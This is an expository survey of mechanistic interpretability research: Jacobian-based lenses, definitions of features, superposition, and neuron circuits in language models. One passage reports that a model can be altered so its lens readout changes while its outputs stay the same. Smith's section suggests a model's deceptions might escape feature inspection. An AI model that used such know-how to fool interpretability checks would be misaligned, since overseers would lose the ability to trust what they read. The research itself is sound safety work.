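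Some computations don't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" only at the tokens of the question or instruction. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language evidently affects the continuation by another route, even though "Spanish" appears in the lens in both cases.

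Nanda replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives. He also expects errors in the directions to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, repeats the spider readout on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. A forum post, *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports worse results than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It isn't clear whether this is because the post used few texts to compute the lens or because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

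The best direction also depends on what one wants to change. In *MicroLens* (2026), pushing the activation at the last token along logit-lens directions made a model output a particular word for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 on, depending on the task. J-lens directions reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. However, J-lens directions were better for swapping a fact that the model still had to reason from. At the layers compared, the logit-lens swap succeeded on only 2% and 16% of items in two tests.

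### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens can't read what is there. The errors Yan and colleagues measured suggest that the lens is at least partly responsible.

The R-lens, described in the forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, provides stronger evidence for this. It is a version of the J-lens that freezes some nonlinear terms when computing the derivatives, much as Golden does. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, divides the credit evenly between the two sides of each gate, and leaves attention unchanged. For the product (2a + b)(a − b) at (3, 1), an even split gives a credit of 16.5 to a and −2.5 to b, halfway between the credits from freezing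 one factor and those from freezing the other.

When a model was asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions for intermediate steps reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested, so the early readouts reflect information the models use to answer. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

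Averaging also adds noise to the J-lens, because it counts every position equally, including those with very large or erratic derivatives. Yan and colleagues computed the lens using only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest connections. On Qwen3-8B, this increased the average number of places per prompt where the correct intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens from 18.7 to 22.1. When they kept only the top 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5.

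In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, from a fellowship project led by Kola Ayonrinde. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports eight clusters per layer. The J++ lens then combines these Jacobians into one matrix using learned weights, which mainly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

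Using a separate Jacobian for each cluster resembles using a separate matrix for each region of a ReLU network. But the J++ lens merges these Jacobians again, so its improvement comes from a cleaner average rather than from describing each cluster separately.

### Derivatives in directions that never occur

A derivative describes how the output would change if the activation moved in a given direction, even if no text ever moves it that way. Suppose the two coordinates of an activation vector, a and b, are always equal. Three networks that compute a, b and 10a − 9b then give the same output for every activation that occurs. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), so a lens based on gradients would give different results for networks that behave identically.

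Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, proved a general version of this. Under mild mathematical conditions, another smooth function always exists that matches the network on all activations that occur but has an almost arbitrarily different J-lens. They also altered a copy of Llama 3.2 3B so that, for a sentence about bananas, "banana" dropped out of the top of the lens's list and the unrelated word "toaster" took first place. The model's outputs stayed almost exactly the same. A lens readout therefore doesn't prove what a model is computing if someone had a reason to change the readout, or if a training process rewarded changing it.

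As a remedy, Mackey and colleagues tried using only the directions in which real activations vary. The readouts were substantially worse in most tests, because the remaining derivatives tended to cancel when averaged. Much of the lens's usefulness apparently comes from directions that real activations rarely or never take. Mackey and colleagues think training normally shapes the network's behavior in those directions in an informative way, but say it is difficult to guarantee what information it preserves.

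### The lens as a decomposition

The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. When Claude's activations related to blackmail, the lens showed the fragment "black", and for "photosynthesis" it showed only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue. On questions whose unstated step was a word longer than one token, this lens did much better than the J-lens, but it sometimes showed the answer instead of the step, as the tuned lens does.

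The vocabulary also supplies a list of parts, one lens vector per token. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, any activation can be written as a combination of lens vectors in many different ways. To get a meaningful combination, Gurnee and colleagues allowed only a few vectors and no negative strengths. They added vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would, and typically ended up with about 25 in the middle layers. They call the set of activations one can build this way the J-space.

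This is the kind of decomposition Olah argues is needed, with a readable label on every part, but it is very incomplete. The 25 or so vectors explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. The rest includes much of the information about grammar and other low-level details.

The small part that they do explain matters a great deal for some tasks. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split a vector for each item, derived without the lens, into a combination of lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variation. Swapping the combination for another item's put that other item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

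Even within this small part, the list of words is incomplete. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear in one readout without any indication of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model organizes these concepts in ways a list can't capture.

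## What makes a part independently understandable

Words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" are one possible set of parts for an activation vector. To compare this set with others, we need to know what a decomposition should recover. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues turned Olah's idea of separately understandable parts into a condition they call decomposability, which requires activations to consist of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features.

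A part can meet this condition even if it makes no sense without the rest of the network. For example, we have to read the earlier parity program to learn what its single bit records. After that, a 1 always means "odd", and we can interpret it on a new input without checking anything else.

### Four kinds of independence

Researchers use the word "independent" for at least four properties:

- **Meaning:** We can say what a part stands for without knowing the values of the other parts.
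- **Intervention:** We can change the part alone and predict the effect.
- **Statistics:** In the data, the part's value gives no information about the values of the other parts.
- **Addition:** The part contributes the same vector whatever the other parts are, and these contributions add up to the activation vector.

Each of the last three properties can fail while the others hold. For example, a network might store "beach" and "sunny" along separate directions. The two often occur in the same photos, so they are not statistically independent, but "sunny" means the same thing on a beach as on a street.

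Parts can be meaningful on their own without adding up to the activation. Suppose a network stores the color of a patch as a point in a plane, with brightness as the distance from the origin and hue as the angle. Both have clear meanings, we can change either one alone, and they may be unrelated in the data. But no fixed vector represents the hue, because the effect of changing the hue depends on the brightness. Turning the hue by 90 degrees moves the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) if the brightness is 1, and from (3, 0) to (0, 3) if it is 3.

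In the film reviews from earlier, we can't predict how an intervention such as adding "good" will affect the verdict without knowing whether the review contains "not". Adding "good" makes "positive" more likely in most reviews, but less likely in those that contain "not". This is true even if the network stores "good" and "not" along separate directions and reviewers negate all words equally often.

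Decomposability means that each part can be understood independently of the others, while linear encoding means that the parts contribute independently to a sum. More recent definitions emphasize intervention. Barez and colleagues treat a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and they expect that strengthening or suppressing it will change the behavior associated with that concept. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions and components of circuits, which share the property that one can intervene on them. The paper contrasts this with causal representation learning, where researchers assume that true hidden factors generated the data and try to recover them.

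Olah's argument depends on the parts being independent in meaning, because only then can researchers describe each part once instead of describing every activation pattern. The other properties help researchers find parts or test them.

### A message in two shares

A network can satisfy the statistical and additive conditions perfectly and still have parts that mean nothing. Suppose a layer has to store a message m, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It stores two numbers instead. The first, k, is the result of a coin flip. The second is m XOR k, which is 1 if m and k differ and 0 otherwise.

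| Message m | First number (k) | Second number (m XOR k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second number is 1 half the time whether the message is 0 or 1, so we can't learn anything about the message from that number alone, or from k alone. Knowing one of the two numbers also doesn't help us predict the other, because all four rows are equally common. Cryptographers use the same method, called a one-time pad, to encrypt messages. The activation vector is k times (1, 0) plus the second number times (0, 1), so the contributions add.

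But a second number of 1 means "message 1" if k is 0 and "message 0" if k is 1. Intervening on k doesn't work either, because setting it to 1 could produce either message, depending on the second number. Flipping k always reverses the message, but we can't tell what the new message is without knowing the old one.

The next layer can easily recover the message. If s is the second number, then

m = ReLU(k + s) − 2·ReLU(k + s − 1)

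in all four cases, so two neurons are enough. A linear probe can't find the message, for the same reason that no direction encoded "a and b are equal" in an earlier example. The smallest part with a meaning of its own is the pair, which stands for 0 if its numbers are equal and 1 if they differ. Anyone who splits the pair into single numbers has split too far.

The two numbers hide the message this well only when it is 1 half the time. If it is 1 for one input in a hundred, the numbers are equal for the other 99, and an investigator would notice the strong correlation and look at them together. Many of the features researchers look for are rare, so such correlations would often help.

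*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a historical proposal similar to this example. The proposal combines two lists of bits by shuffling one and taking the XOR, so recovering either list requires knowing the other. The method needs very long lists, and Wattenberg and Viégas consider it far from the design of current language models.

Wattenberg and Viégas think a different mechanism is more likely in practice. Suppose a text mentions that Ana lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo. A model could add one marker vector to "Ana" and "Rome" and another to "Ben" and "Oslo", and later layers could pair up the tokens whose markers match. Some evidence suggests that transformers do this. The markers could be practically random, as long as different ones are far apart, so asking what a particular marker stands for would be useless. They expect that the usual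 methods for finding features might miss this information.

Language models also make many XORs readable along a direction. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) found this even for combinations that seem useless, such as the XOR of "has_true" and "has_banana". One reader suggested that these XORs are a side effect of the model representing feature A slightly differently when B is present. For example, the same attention head may carry information about both features, and attend less to A when it also attends to B.

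A probe could read the XOR of A and B perfectly from a very small interaction between them, even one that later layers may never use. Suppose A alone gives the vector (1, 0, 0), B alone gives (0, 1, 0), and both together give (1, 1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1, 0). The first coordinate plus the second minus 20 times the third is then 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. If this explanation is right, the contributions of real features add up only approximately.

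### Definitions of a feature

Olah's 2022 essay considers four definitions of a feature. He wants a definition that distinguishes a car detector from one that responds to both cars and cats, because the car detector seems to capture something important about images, while the other looks like an arbitrary mixture.

The easiest definition of a feature is a property of the input that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. Olah dislikes this definition because it excludes anything people don't understand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, which might rely on a chemical structure that chemists don't yet recognize. The definition also fails to exclude arbitrary combinations such as "contains a car or a cat", which are easy to put into words. Requiring ordinary concepts wouldn't solve this, because "pet"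 is an ordinary concept and roughly means "cat, dog, hamster and so on".

Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, so any mixture, such as "car or cat", qualifies. Elhage and colleagues object that this definition ignores what made features interesting, which is that the same ones form reliably in different models.

Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, though he admits that this is fuzzy. One difficulty is that the same vectors can be divided in several ways. If "car" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) can build all the same vectors. For example, the vector for "car" is half of "car plus cat" plus half of "car minus cat".

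We need another criterion to choose between these two sets of parts, such as using as few active parts as possible. Suppose that in 1,000 photos, 50 contain only a car, 50 contain only a cat, and one contains both. Describing all of them takes 102 active parts if the parts are "car" and "cat", but 201 if they are the sum and the difference. This result depends on the photos, because if cars and cats always appeared together, the sum alone would be enough.

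The last definition is that a feature is anything to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. Curves are a feature, for instance, because curve detectors appear in all sufficiently sophisticated image networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind, though they call it "slightly circular", presumably because it is hard to tell whether a network is large enough except by checking whether its neurons have become easy to interpret. The definition also makes what counts as a feature depend on the task. A general image network probably wouldn't dedicate a neuron to "car or cat", but a network trained to sort photos into "car or cat" and "neither" would need an output for that.

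Wattenberg and Viégas think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computations. Some features describe the input, such as "apple". Others belong to an intermediate step, such as "food and hunger", or to the output, such as "open mouth". This definition includes the marker vectors, which describe nothing in the input. It also suggests why some features are hard to interpret. Researchers often try to explain a feature by the inputs that activate it, even when its purpose is to prepare an output.

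### Composition and its costs

A network can use fewer neurons if it represents parts that can be combined. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains this with an example that Thorpe devised in 1989, in which neurons represent colored shapes. With four colors and four shapes, a network could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each color and each shape. The difference grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four possible values each have more than a million combinations but only 40 values.

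The person studying the network benefits too, but only because "red" means the same thing for a circle as for a square. A network could also represent the 16 combinations with four neurons, by giving each its own pattern of ones and zeros. That uses the fewest neurons, but most colors and shapes would then have no direction of their own.

The 16-neuron version is another example of why a successful probe isn't enough to show that something is a part. Adding up the four neurons for red shapes gives a perfect detector for "red", but Olah doesn't think this network has a "red" feature, only features for combinations of color and shape.

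Separate neurons for colors and shapes also lose some information. A red circle next to a blue square activates the "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" neurons, and so does a blue circle next to a red square. The 16-neuron version distinguishes the two scenes.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe how a network could solve this problem while still reusing its parts. To represent a duck on top of a capybara, it could multiply the duck's vector by one matrix and the capybara's by another, then add the results:

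r = A·duck + B·capybara

Swapping the animals changes the sum. But "duck" now has two directions, one for each position, so a method that searches for directions would list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

Echo features could make a direction good for predicting behavior but bad for changing it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy, or echo, of the previous token's vector to the current one. A probe for toxic language, trained only on harmless words at the ends of prompts, might learn the direction for "the previous word was toxic". Subtracting that direction would leave the direction for "this word is toxic" untouched. Several studies have found that the best directions for predicting and for steering differ, but Wattenberg and Viégas describe echo features as a speculative explanation.

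### Parts and modules

Splitting a network into modules is different from splitting its activations into parts. A module is a group of components, such as neurons or attention heads, that mostly interact with one another, while a part is a quantity that an activation vector contains. A module with a clear boundary can still have outputs that nobody could interpret separately. For example, it could compute the message from the XOR example and pass on the two shares.

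Olah considers modules helpful but not essential. He calls features the "ultimate kind of modularity" because once we know them, we can think about each weight separately, as a connection between two features.

Some image networks contain larger structures. When designers split a layer into parallel branches, similar neurons end up in the same branch. Olah also mentions a small experiment that found a similar organization in a network without branches. The pattern doesn't hold in later layers, and he suspects this is because those layers represent more features than they have dimensions, which would hide the connections between related features. If so, researchers may have to find the features before they can find the larger structures.

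*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, directions, circuits and whole populations of neurons as compatible objects of explanation at different scales. This is consistent with Olah's view but doesn't settle which scale has to come first.

### Smith's case against features

All these definitions assume that networks consist of features. Lewis Smith questions this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space. But he doubts both that they represent all or nearly all of their features this way and that every such direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalog of directions would describe the network completely.

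Smith first asks what counts as a single meaning. It isn't clear whether "dog" is one simple concept or a combination of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variation of "dog". A longer list of atoms isn't necessarily better. If a network combines three colors with three shapes, a method that is allowed too many atoms could list nine colored shapes instead of the three colors and three shapes the network uses. At the extreme, it could list one atom for every example in the data.

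Another objection is that some parts have no meaning in terms of the input or output. Many computer programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably find no pattern. Smith also studied how small language models make a verb agree with its noun across a relative clause. Several features tracked whether the noun was singular or plural, but the texts with the highest activations suggested more specific roles.

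These are good objections to a common way of labeling features, but not to decomposability. A counter in a program always means "the number of repetitions so far", whatever values the other variables have, even though we have to look at the program to learn that.

Smith's more radical objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the mental board is as hard as on the real one. If every decision required looking up another representation, the process would never end. At some point, the system must simply be disposed to act in a certain way.

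Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess system that searches through possible future moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because the positions it found after A were better on average. The system as a whole treats A as better, but the reason may not be stored in any particular part of it. Similarly, bacteria behave as if they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, though nothing inside them represents this goal. If a language model's goals or deceptions worked like this, researchers could check every feature and not find them.

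The search program in the chess example has variables for the position it is examining and its estimate of how good that position is. A programmer would use them to explain why it chose A, so the example doesn't show that activations lack understandable parts. But it does show that a list of variables isn't an explanation without the operations that connect them. This is a serious problem for the idea of making a model safe by enumerating its features, which is one of Smith's main targets. It is less of a problem for Olah's argument, which also requires understanding the weights. Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

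One of Smith's readers doubted that existing methods could distinguish a network without features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the feature model would be evidence against it. He counts features that need several dimensions as evidence against the version of that model in which every feature is a single direction. Another reader thought that directions should appear wherever a network has to make a decision, because there is always a direction at right angles to the boundary between "yes" and "no". Smith replied that this is an empirical question, and that the best reason to believe in such directions is that researchers have found many of them.

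In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the infinite regress refutes any version in which every atom has a single human meaning. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature "understands" it. He finds it more defensible to claim that atoms are the network's internal format, which people may not be able to interpret, but he is skeptical of that too.

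The regress does show that a label explains very little. Saying that a network has an Arabic feature poorly explains how it recognizes Arabic, because the feature might respond to the alphabet alone or also to the grammar. But the regress stops if we can explain how the weights compute the feature from simpler ones, and how they compute those from the tokens. Smith's argument therefore rules out a catalog of features as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out searching for parts.

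### Whether the network or the observer decides

If "dog" can be one concept or many, whether something counts as a single part might depend only on the person describing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it is meaningful to ask how well a proposed explanation fits a network.

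*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content, as philosophers do. In a neural network, the vehicle is a pattern of activation, and the content is what the pattern is about. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "coffee" that activates on coffins. People may have mislabeled the content of such a feature, but we still wouldn't know whether the pattern works as a single unit inside the network.

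To find out, we can look at what later layers do with it. Suppose a neuron n is 1 for cars and cats and 0 for everything else. If no later layer ever treats cars and cats differently, "car or cat" is a single part of this network, however strange it seems to us. But suppose another neuron, w, is 1 for anything with wheels, and the next layer computes

ReLU(n + w − 1) and ReLU(n − w)

For a photo of a single object, the first is 1 only if the object is a car, and the second only if it is a cat. The network now uses n differently depending on w, so n fails the test of independent meaning. "Car" and "cat" are better parts. This is a fact about the weights, so it would be true even if nobody had words for cars or cats.

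The weights don't fully determine which concepts we should use to explain a network. If some later neurons respond to all dogs and others only to greyhounds, the network uses both concepts, and which one we should mention depends on what we want to explain. People also have to name the concepts. If AlphaFold does use an undiscovered chemical structure, every later layer might process it as a single unit, but chemists would still have to work out what it is.

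## Single neurons as the parts

Neurons are the obvious candidates for independently understandable parts. The architecture defines all of them, so nobody has to find them by searching or by training a second network. Researchers began with neurons, largely gave up on them between 2020 and 2023, and returned to them in 2026.

### Why features might line up with neurons

A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately creates pressure during training to keep features on separate neurons. Suppose an MLP layer with two neurons has to pass on two features, A and B. If A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0, 1), a ReLU changes nothing, whether one or both are present. If A instead has the direction (1, 1) and B has (1, −1), the ReLU turns B alone into (1, 0). When both are present, their sum is (2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. B's contribution therefore depends on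 A, since B adds (1, 0) when A is absent and (1, −1) when A is present.

Separate neurons also filter out noise better. Suppose a neuron should fire only when the evidence for a car exceeds 1. If the same neuron also receives evidence for cats, weak evidence of 0.6 for each adds up to 1.2, and the neuron fires. With separate neurons for cars and cats, neither would fire.

The residual stream lacks this pressure to align features with axes, because each layer reads the stream through a matrix, which can pick out a diagonal direction as easily as an axis. The same is true of an MLP layer's output, because the second matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations. Only the values between the nonlinearity and the second matrix have a privileged basis.

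In the gated MLP layers of current models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately. The neurons still form a privileged basis, since SiLU and the multiplication both act on one neuron at a time.

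But a layer that has to represent more features than it has neurons can't give each feature a neuron of its own.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A second example seemed to explain how such neurons arise. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls finding, with Olah in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read, and published the circuit in 2020 as an example of superposition.

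In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make the neurons of language models clearer by changing the nonlinearity. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each value in a layer by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If four neurons all have the value 4, each is multiplied by a weight of one quarter, which gives 1. A neuron with the value 4 next to three zeros keeps about 3.8. This favors patterns that use few neurons. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, and the models performed about as well as before.

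However, other features may have become harder to find. The researchers had to add a normalisation step after the SoLU to preserve performance, and this step can scale small activations back up. They suspected that the models kept some features as patterns of small activations across many neurons, which someone examining one neuron at a time would miss.

Two results from 2023 were more discouraging. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and by its most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. That figure can't be compared directly with the 35% from the SoLU experiment, because the models and standards were different.

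### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made superposition precise in 2022. They proposed that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. The smallest example stores three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we measure how far the activation vector extends along its direction. Each direction reads itself with a factor of 1 and the other two with a factor of −0.5:

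reading of A = (strength of A) − 0.5 × (strength of B) − 0.5 × (strength of C)

A ReLU on the readings then removes the negative ones.

| Features present | Activation vector | Readings of A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature at a time comes through perfectly. Two features come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

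Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together and cause errors in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A network that gave A and B their own axes and ignored C would be wrong on 100 out of 10,000. If each feature is present half the time, both designs fail on half the inputs. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the directions for sparse features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, so each feature interferes much less with the others.

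Each of the plane's two coordinates is a mixture. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C.

The triangle can't occur in a layer of ReLU neurons, though. A ReLU applied to the two coordinates would turn C into (0, 0) and erase it. Since the activations of ReLU neurons are never negative, two features can't point more than 90 degrees apart. Features can still share neurons in pairs. Four neurons have six possible pairs, so a layer could represent six features by switching on a different pair for each. If only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. But if the feature for neurons 1 and 2 and the feature for neurons 3 and 4 are both present, all four neurons are on, which also happens when the features for neurons 1 and 3 and for neurons 2 and 4 are present.

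Every neuron in this layer takes part in three features, which need not be related. It makes sense for them to be features that rarely occur together, such as cat faces and car fronts.

Polysemanticity is therefore an observation about neurons, while superposition is one possible explanation of it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes others. A layer with two neurons could represent two features along diagonal directions at right angles to each other. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. A layer might also represent features nonlinearly, like the earlier code that gives each of 16 colored shapes its own pattern on four neurons.

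How researchers should look for features depends on why the features don't match single neurons. If the features only lie at an angle to the neuron axes, a rotation could line them up. If they are in superposition, there are more features than neurons, so researchers need a list of directions longer than the list of neurons. Many have trained sparse autoencoders to find that longer list.

### Circuits made of neurons

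That choice may have rested partly on an unfair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies compared sparse autoencoders with the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons' activations. They repeated the comparison with the neurons themselves.

Their main test was whether a few neurons can account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average values. They measured the result as

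faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The baseline is this difference when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the difference is 6 for the full model, 0 for the baseline and 5.4 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, although the model has roughly 460,000 at each token. Removing only those neurons almost eliminated the preference. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which is expected if the nonlinearity tends to align features with neurons.

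To match sparse autoencoders, the researchers also needed a better way to estimate the effects. Their method, RelP, freezes nonlinear steps much as Golden does, but divides the credit at each gate evenly. They used this linear approximation only to select neurons, then tested the selected circuits on the original model. Errors in the approximation could therefore have made a circuit look worse than it was, but not better.

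They then traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer, but changing each of the other five did. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

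A small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. One neuron in the "say Austin" group, for instance, has the description "words ending in 'un'". Choosing between two verb forms is also a narrow task, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The classic examples, read again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an essay that the field misread its most famous examples. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames, and to the spray from fireboats, while round shapes make its activation negative.

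The older interpretation came from feature visualization, which uses gradients to create an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained many animals, and the process tended to add whiskers or fur to whatever shape activated the neuron. Goodfire's researchers kept the process closer to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

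According to 高, the "dog neurons" in the second example detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Both cars and dogs can fit that description, and later neurons combine this information with other evidence to tell them apart. Cammarata adds that nothing in the network reads information about cars from the place where it is supposedly stored, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

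If the new readings are right, these neurons have independent meanings. For example, "V shape" means the same thing in a picture of a cat as in a picture of a car. But these are only two examples, and refuting them doesn't show that superposition never occurs in neurons.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements, using the same data and model size. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas nearly all of them had been hard to interpret in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had several, but they didn't group unrelated things together.

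In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were reportedly interpretable, and one had reportedly merged ten detectors for curves at different angles. This suggests that networks can save space by merging similar features. But cutting a layer of curve detectors is a fairly mild test, because curves occur in almost every image and superposition works best for rare features.

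From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles had a single main function, though many of these also had related minor uses. About 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%. The results were similar for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job, and warns against treating the number as precise. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Those responses could count as three jobs under a stricter standard, or as one if weak activations are ignored. Some apparent extra jobs also came from using a tool that looked only at the preceding text. When Cammarata examined these cases, the *Titanic* neuron was often detecting that the next word would be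 "boat".

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each new use makes sense given the previous one. Recursive generalization predicts that a neuron's uses will be related, which superposition does not require.

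But a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. 高 describes a neuron that might start by responding to rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and end with green broccoli. This history would explain why the neuron responds to both dogs and broccoli, but someone who saw it fire couldn't tell which of the two was present, so the neuron wouldn't be a part we can understand on its own. To show that recursive generalization differs from superposition, researchers would have to predict what a neuron will respond to next before it does, or have people judge which combinations are related without knowing which ones came from real neurons.

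### Predicting when neurons fire

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas more precisely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neurons to zero in the small MLPs, or experts, that the model routed it to. This increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. The researchers tested these in several ways:

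- **Detection:** A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages.
- **Simulation:** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
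- **Writing:** Agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because it requires new text. Detection is a weaker test, because a model told only that a neuron has something to do with Colorado can easily distinguish Colorado passages from random ones, even if the neuron fires for just some of them. Despite its 95% accuracy, the judge could also be unreliable in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of the passages it flagged would be wrong.

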